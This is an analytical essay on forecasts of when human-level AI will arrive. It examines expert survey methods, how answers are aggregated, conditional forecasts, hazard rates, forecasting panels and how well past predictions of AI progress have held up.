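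Before the questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concern tasks rather than occupations, respondents read an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will prevent HLMI by then, or that HLMI is impossible, would lower the figure to 45%. It is less clear how to adjust for a deliberate slowdown, since some respondents may have counted one as a negative disruption and others not.

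The questions about full automation of labour did not include this instruction. Grace and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason why respondents put full automation about 70 years later than the other milestone, although the two are nearly the same. The analysts fitted gamma curves to these answers too, so any doubt about whether full automation would ever happen became a later date.

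Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much the choice of curve matters. A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's points but not always all three, and some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, and the combined forecast hardly changed. But the flexible curves also end at 100%, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of leaving out "never".

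### Averaging people who disagree

The way analysts combine the individual curves has a much larger effect. Adamczewski gives these dates for the 2023 survey:

| Question | Curve and average | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

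Part of the difference comes from pooling two questions that produced very different answers. The rest comes almost entirely from taking the median of people's probabilities in each year instead of the mean. The median and mean can differ widely when opinion is polarised, as Adamczewski found it was for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, where many answers were near 0% and many others near 100%.

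If six of ten researchers give a milestone a 5% chance and four give it 95%, the mean is 41% and the median is 5%. If two of the six switch to 95%, the mean rises to 59% and the median jumps to 95%. The mean is steadier, but none of the ten gave a probability near it.

The mean also explains the strange date of 2843, because a minority of the curves stay low for hundreds of years and lower the average. Few researchers probably had the 29th century in mind. If the survey had asked for *p*, much of the delay might have appeared as doubt about whether full automation will happen. The median has the opposite fault, since it does not reflect how sceptical the rest are once most people are nearly certain.

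Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 10% and 1%, the result is 3.2%. If the second answer is 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1%, while the ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% can make the result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is more confident that nobody should reduce the survey to one date, and he recommends quoting at least two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also show how widely respondents disagree. The middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. This is good advice, but the survey didn't ask for *p*, and no reanalysis can recover it.

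### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Other forecasts intentionally exclude deliberate slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, governments intervening to slow it down. It admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming none. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a similar condition on the group's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

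A conditional forecast is useful to a government that is deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A university planning its courses needs to know what will actually happen. It has to add its own estimate of *s*, the chance of a slowdown:

P(by *t*) = (1 − *s*) × P(by *t* without a slowdown) + *s* × P(by *t* with one)

The result depends on how long the slowdown would last. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal for an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a slowdown on roughly that scale, and that her other numbers for some milestone are as follows:

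| By the end of | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2030 | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| 2035 | 90% | 40% | 75% |

With a slowdown, the chances in the early years are still above zero because the milestone could arrive before the slowdown takes hold. If we draw straight lines between the rows, her median moves less than a year and a half, from the end of 2028 to spring 2030. Her date for a 75% chance moves almost four years, from early 2032 to the end of 2035. A modest chance of a long delay shifts the median only a little and the later dates much more, which is another reason to look at more than the median.

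This calculation treats slowdowns as equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, but governments are probably more likely to act if progress is alarmingly fast. In the extreme case, the forecaster's entire 30% chance of a slowdown would fall on futures in which the milestone would otherwise have come by the end of 2028. Those futures had a 50% probability, so only 20 points would remain without a slowdown. Adding the 3 points for early arrival despite a slowdown gives 23%, well below the 38% in the table.

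The formula still holds in that case, but its first probability has to come from the futures in which no slowdown happens. That would be 20/70, or 29%, while the chance if everyone left AI alone is still 50%. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that everyone leaves AI alone, so combining them with a separate guess at the chance of a slowdown will tend to overstate the chance of early arrival.

A missing condition can also make two forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presents this as disagreeing with the AI Futures Project. But he doesn't say that his figure assumes no slowdown, and he adds that collective action to limit progress would delay the milestone. A forecaster who gave a 55% chance if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that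 ruled out 2027, would give 44% overall. The two may really disagree, but we can't tell from these statements by how much.

### The yearly chance of arrival

The hazard rate is the chance that a milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Actuaries use the same idea for the chance that someone who has reached 80 will die before turning 81. If the chance of non-arrival falls from *A* to *B* over *n* years, the average hazard rate is 1 − (*B*/*A*)^(1/*n*).

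The experts' overall figures from the Forecasting Research Institute imply a chance of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% a year from then until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century. Using *F* alone, without the 80%, would give a rate that climbs to 100% by 2100, because *F* covers only cases where the milestone is reached by then.

Hazard rates, the yearly chance of reaching a milestone that hasn't yet been reached, can show differences between forecasts that their medians don't show. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His hazard rate is about 20% a year between the first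 two dates and only about 4% a year after that. Kokotajlo's dates imply about 50% a year from January 2027 to April 2030, with no such drop. Both have since shortened their timelines.

Lifland lengthened his model's forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. If 2030 came without an Automated Coder, such a problem would be more likely to be real, so he should expect a longer wait even if he doesn't believe that programming will become harder to automate that year. His forecast has no separate probability *p* that the milestone is ever reached, so the last 10% of its probability, which falls after October 2070, has to include "never".

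### What a long wait should change

Doubt about whether a milestone will come and doubt about when can both make the hazard rate fall. Suppose that Dana gives a milestone an 80% chance of being achievable and, if it is, a 10% chance of arriving each year. Erik is sure that it will come, but he gives even odds to a yearly chance of 20% and one of 2%. If it doesn't arrive, they should revise their views like this:

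| Years without arrival | Dana: ever comes | Dana: comes next year | Erik: ever comes | Erik: comes next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 100% | 11% |
| 10 | 58% | 5.8% | 100% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3% | 100% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 14% | 1.4% | 100% | 2.0% |

Dana becomes steadily less convinced that the milestone is possible, and her yearly chance shrinks towards zero. Erik concludes that he is in the slow case, and his yearly chance settles at 2%. Their yearly chances fall in much the same way for the first twenty years, so a reader can't tell from the fall alone which doubt a forecaster has. Most forecasters should have some of both doubts.

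Failure to reach a milestone in a given period is strong evidence against it only for forecasters who expected it in that period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will ever be reached (*p*), and a 5% chance that it will be reached by the end of 2030 if it is reached at all (*F*(2030)). If 2030 ends without it, she should lower her *p* only to 79%. If her *F*(2030) had been 90%, Bayes' rule would lower her *p* to 29%. In practice she should also suspect that her dates were wrong, since she could be right that the milestone will be reached but badly wrong about when.

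These calculations are based only on whether AGI has arrived, but forecasters will also see how much the best systems improve in the meantime. If those systems improve every year for a decade and still fall short of AGI, it is more likely that forecasters underestimated how far away it was than that current methods can't reach it. A decade of little improvement would be much stronger evidence that current methods can't reach AGI.

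In 2025, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress was plausible that year and it had not happened. He also thought it was reasonable to argue that the time horizon's continued, fairly fast doubling made the trend more trustworthy and could justify a higher chance of full automation by 2033. He judged that the absence of a breakthrough mattered more. METR's faster estimates a few months later were a reason to reverse part of that reduction.

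## What do expert surveys predict?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with almost the same questions each time. The main one asks when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people), and a separate one asks the same about every occupation. The combined answers are:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
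|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Two of the dates differ slightly in other sources. A preliminary report, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), put HLMI at 2059 instead of 2060, and Adamczewski got 2110 instead of 2116 for all occupations when he reanalysed the 2023 answers.

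Both questions include an instruction to think about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. A late date should therefore mean that a researcher expects slow progress, not slow adoption.

### Who answers

In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts has since widened the survey to six conferences and journals. For the fourth round it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in these in 2023, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. The analysts then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

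Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to every author it can reach, describes the topic only vaguely and pays people to take part. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions. Grace also found that researchers with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and that those who did take part expected HLMI sooner than others. A fully representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date.

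*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to reply. Grace's checks can't exclude this, because nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer. Because so few people reply, a modest difference in opinion between those who reply and those who don't would change the result a lot. For example, if the 10% who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, and the other 90% would have said 35% on average, the figure for everyone invited is 36.5%.

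### How far the dates have moved

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the expected date moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those two surveys. AI Impacts also recruited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar views to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

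Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asks when one of the best-funded laboratories could, in under a year, build a system to do a particular task, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers had also dated 18 of the tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the forecasts for 15 of those had moved later, although the forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Respondents seem to have revised their general sense of how far away human-level AI is more than their view of what AI would do next.

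*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to people who had answered in 2016. Researchers in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, so opinion about individual tasks has not moved steadily in one direction. The 2019 survey asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks, an easier standard than AI Impacts uses, so its date for human-level AI isn't comparable with the AI Impacts dates.

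Extending the trend in the survey dates would predict researchers' opinions rather than the technology. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 24 years to 18 in the 14 months between the third and fourth surveys, and three more drops of that size at the same pace would bring it to zero in mid-2028. But if researchers had good reason to think their next forecast would be earlier, they should already have moved it.

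The latest answers are also old. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in the month OpenAI released o1, and by September 2026 the frontier had risen about 24 points on the ECI. Respondents might give an earlier date now, but we can only guess how much earlier.

### Every task or every occupation

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later.

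AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between the people who answered can't explain this. The comparison is in effect a large experiment on wording. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the task question tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, the forecast for all tasks reaches 80% in 2110, the same year the forecast for all occupations reaches 50%. For the missing instruction to explain this whole difference, respondents would have to see about a 38% chance (1 − 0.5/0.8) that a disruption would prevent automation that would otherwise have happened by then. That seems higher than the average researcher would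 estimate, though a smaller chance could explain part of the gap.

The other difference is what respondents think about first. Before the occupation question, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and they name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Logically, "every task" includes the hardest parts of that job, but respondents can easily answer with typical tasks in mind.

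In thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz argues that respondents can't believe both dates. AI research is one of the tasks that machines would do better than people, so the 2023 dates describe a world in which machines do the research for almost seventy years before they can fill every job. He asks whether researchers expect civilisation to hold back from using such machines for generations. This is a convincing objection to accepting both dates, but it doesn't show which one to discard.

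A third method gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher thinks their area has covered 30% of the distance in eight years, the remaining 70% would take about 19 years at the same rate (8 × 70/30). The median projection in 2023 was also 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. However, each projection covers a single area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

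The occupation date is probably too late, since the question emphasizes the hardest cases and leaves room for disasters. The task date may well be too early for the opposite reason. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations, so the gap between them is much more a reason to doubt the dates than to doubt that researchers now expect faster progress.

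### Giving a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts also asks for answers in two forms. Half of the respondents give probabilities for fixed periods, and half give years for fixed probabilities. The form shouldn't matter, because someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years can answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance.

Forecasts depend a great deal on whether respondents give probabilities or years. In 2023, those who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, while those who gave years put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

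One possible reason is that asking people for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely encourages them to assume it will arrive, while people who are given a year can express doubt by answering with a low probability. The survey doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The shift is still real, because AI Impacts uses both forms of the question in every round, so each round has the same mixture of errors. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better for tracking changes in opinion than for predicting when HLMI will arrive.

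### What researchers say about speed

In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half. The split was 67% to 10% in 2016 and 56% to 18% in 2022. These are impressions rather than measurements, and recent advances are easier to remember.

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after HLMI. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up its own improvement, and that this could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Two further questions asked for the chance of particular outcomes, and the medians were:

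| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

So the typical researcher expected a big acceleration eventually, but probably not straight away. Only one of these medians has changed since 2016, rising from 50% to 60%. The arrival of ChatGPT led researchers to expect HLMI much sooner, but it didn't change what they expected to follow it.

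Survey results on an intelligence explosion also depend on how it is defined. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as AI building better AI at an increasing pace, so that capabilities grow exponentially, and it too finds researchers divided. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially for years with people doing most of the research, so exponential growth is a much easier condition to meet than the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts question.

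Researchers surveyed in December 2024 also said which global rate of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. Over the same period, respondents' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10%. These responses came long before the pauses and warnings of 2026, so the even split may no longer hold.

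### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel every month to see whether individuals change their minds, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a group that includes computer scientists, economists and technical staff from frontier AI companies. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the general public.

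The experts expect slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but faster progress than the public does. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, while the experts' median was 18%.

Experts also disagree. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. They all answered the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the disagreement.

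### What "23% for rapid progress" means

The panel's most controversial number is 23%, the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario in a question about AI at the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that has not transformed much. The moderate scenario lies in between. The average answer for slow was 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

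Critics objected to this on two grounds. The first was that panellists were asked which of the three scenarios reality would most closely resemble, with no "none of these" option. A panellist who expected AI to outperform every software engineer by 2030 but still write mediocre novels might pick the rapid scenario as the nearest match, even though they expected much of it to be wrong. So the 23% can't be the probability that everything in the description happens.

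The second objection, also raised in the previous section, is that the experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely the scenario was. An expert who is sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. So should an expert who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. But the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

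An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to 46% (0.23/0.5). Some experts may have answered with the probability of rapid progress instead of an expected share, and the results don't show how many did.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed both its report and its online announcement. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that gives the blogger titotal some of the credit, the new text says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors a rapid scenario matching some of the claims. The number is now described correctly, but it still isn't the probability that most readers wanted.

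### Open forecasts and small polls

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which scores them for accuracy. On 26 July 2026, the community forecast was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Each question requires a system to pass specific tests. The second, harder set includes a long conversation with expert judges and having a robot assemble a model car. A system could pass all the tests and still be unable to do many jobs, so these dates should be earlier than those for HLMI.

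People who seek out AI forecasting also tend to expect fast progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's previous forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. They chose to take part, and many presumably knew the organisers' views.

Small polls of researchers deserve little weight. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for a random sample of 1,580. A poll of 103 could therefore find 55% in favour of something that only 45% of the field supports. The choice of whom to ask can distort the result more than a small sample does, and there is no formula for the size of that error.

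*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the AI Impacts survey, only 34% preferred a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of summer 2026, but the questions also differed, so comparing the two results can't show how much it changed.

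### Why the groups disagree

| Group and date of forecast | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Passes a set of tests, including a robotics task | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
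| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Different definitions explain part of this spread, such as the early date on Metaculus, but they make the gap between AI Impacts and the institute harder to explain. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as human labour, so it should arrive well before HLMI. The institute's experts also answered more than a year later, after a period of fast progress. Yet their date is eight years later than the AI Impacts respondents' date.

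The wording of the institute's question may explain its later dates. The question is about occupations, and AI Impacts found that researchers asked about occupations give much later dates than those asked about tasks. It also requires most of the panel to agree that a commercial system meets the standard, which could add a few years. The two groups may therefore disagree less than their dates suggest.

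The shortage of frontier-company staff in the AI Impacts sample probably affects its forecast less than people assume. Portfolio notes that they are likely to be under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the conferences the sample draws on. If they made up 10% of the field but only 2% of the sample, and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 while everyone else gave it 50%, correcting the sample would raise the average from 50.8% to 54%. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability rises by nearly two points a year as it approaches 50%, so the correction would bring forward the date it reaches 50% by less than two years.

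The bigger question is whether frontier staff deserve extra weight, and the surveys can't settle it. Frontier staff see unreleased models and know how quickly their work is changing, but they may also have financial reasons for optimism and mostly meet people who share it. Giving them half the total weight would make the average in this example 70% and move the date about ten years earlier.

Much of the disagreement is real. Wording explains some of the wide spread Adamczewski found in the 2023 answers, since he combined the questions about tasks and occupations. But the split over the Millennium Prize Problems came from one panel answering the same question, so differences in wording can't explain it.

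The surveys don't show how much of this real disagreement is about speed. Two researchers whose AGI dates are thirty years apart may expect the same rate of progress but disagree about how far there is to go. The institute could ask its panel to predict the top ECI score in September 2027. Steady progress implies a score of about 181, while the faster pace that METR found inside Anthropic implies about 195. If experts with early and late AGI dates predicted nearly the same score, they would be disagreeing about the distance to AGI rather than the speed of progress.

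## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Several groups have compared forecasts of AI progress from the past few years with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks the 2025 predictions of 421 survey respondents, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the group's own scenario, AI 2027, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027.

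| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
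| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman AI by end of 2027 | 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 | Too fast |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Most forecasters, 2025–26 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | April 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd, 2025–26 | 80% time horizon of 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October | Close |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
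| Most forecasters, 2025 | No large effect on GDP or employment by now | None so far | Right |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to repair real faults in software.

### Test scores

The oldest of these records comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

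| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models after 2022 contributed to all of them. Anyone who had seen the MATH scores jump would have raised the other three probabilities at once. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore understates the chance of all four happening.

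The tournament does not suggest that forecasters underestimate technological progress in general. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also much too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

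The institute's newer panel underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%. But a comment on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 53% would mean eight. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so this test can't show how far off the experts were, though they clearly guessed too low.

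Respondents to the AI Digest survey did much better. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. It was 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity. They may have avoided the panel's error because they already believed in fast progress. But within the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

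In another case, forecasters expected slower progress than a linear extrapolation implied. ForecastBench measures how well AI systems predict events, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the trend instead. The best AI system trailed superforecasters by 0.017 points on a measure of error, and AI had improved by 0.015 points in a year, which implied that it would catch up in November 2026.

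In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, about four months earlier than the straight-line projection. The panel had forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters, not match them, so its dates may turn out less wrong than they look. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. That is a fair reason to doubt what the result means, but the data advantage was also a reason to expect the result early. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest on a wide variety of events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

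### The 2054 forecast and the proofs of 2026

The biggest miss is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The median forecast still allowed for early success, with about a 4% chance by that date if the chance was the same every year. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

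Forecasters were surprised again within weeks. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the Millennium problems.

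This proof is the most firmly verified of the three major claims. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it runs to 17 million lines. A day later, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers found no unproven assumptions and that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no error.

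However, no person fully understands the argument yet, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Claude also had human help, as Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics he had mastered.

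OpenAI's September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof that the equations can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the problem is probably solved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof.

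The third claim covers only half of a problem. In October OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page written proof and that the other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

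The 2054 forecast looks badly wrong whatever the prize committee decides, even though a defender could insist that AI must solve the problem without human guidance. An OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and the remaining doubts about it concern the paper more than the theorem. There is more serious doubt about what these proofs mean for AI's other abilities. Understanding AI suggests that AI may still struggle to plan a wedding even if it can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

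### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI 2027 is the most detailed forecast that turned out too fast. An initial grading put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged it to be 70–90%. The scenario covers about 32 months, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 70–90% of its pace, the same events would take 36 to 46 months, ending between spring 2028 and early 2029.

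Part of the shortfall may come from the grading. The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers noticeably in early 2025. A METR study published after the scenario gave evidence against this, so the graders lowered their estimate of the starting level. The AI Futures Project says this arguably made the grade for AI assistance too harsh, because assistance grew a good deal during 2025 from a lower base. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion forecast for the largest AI company.

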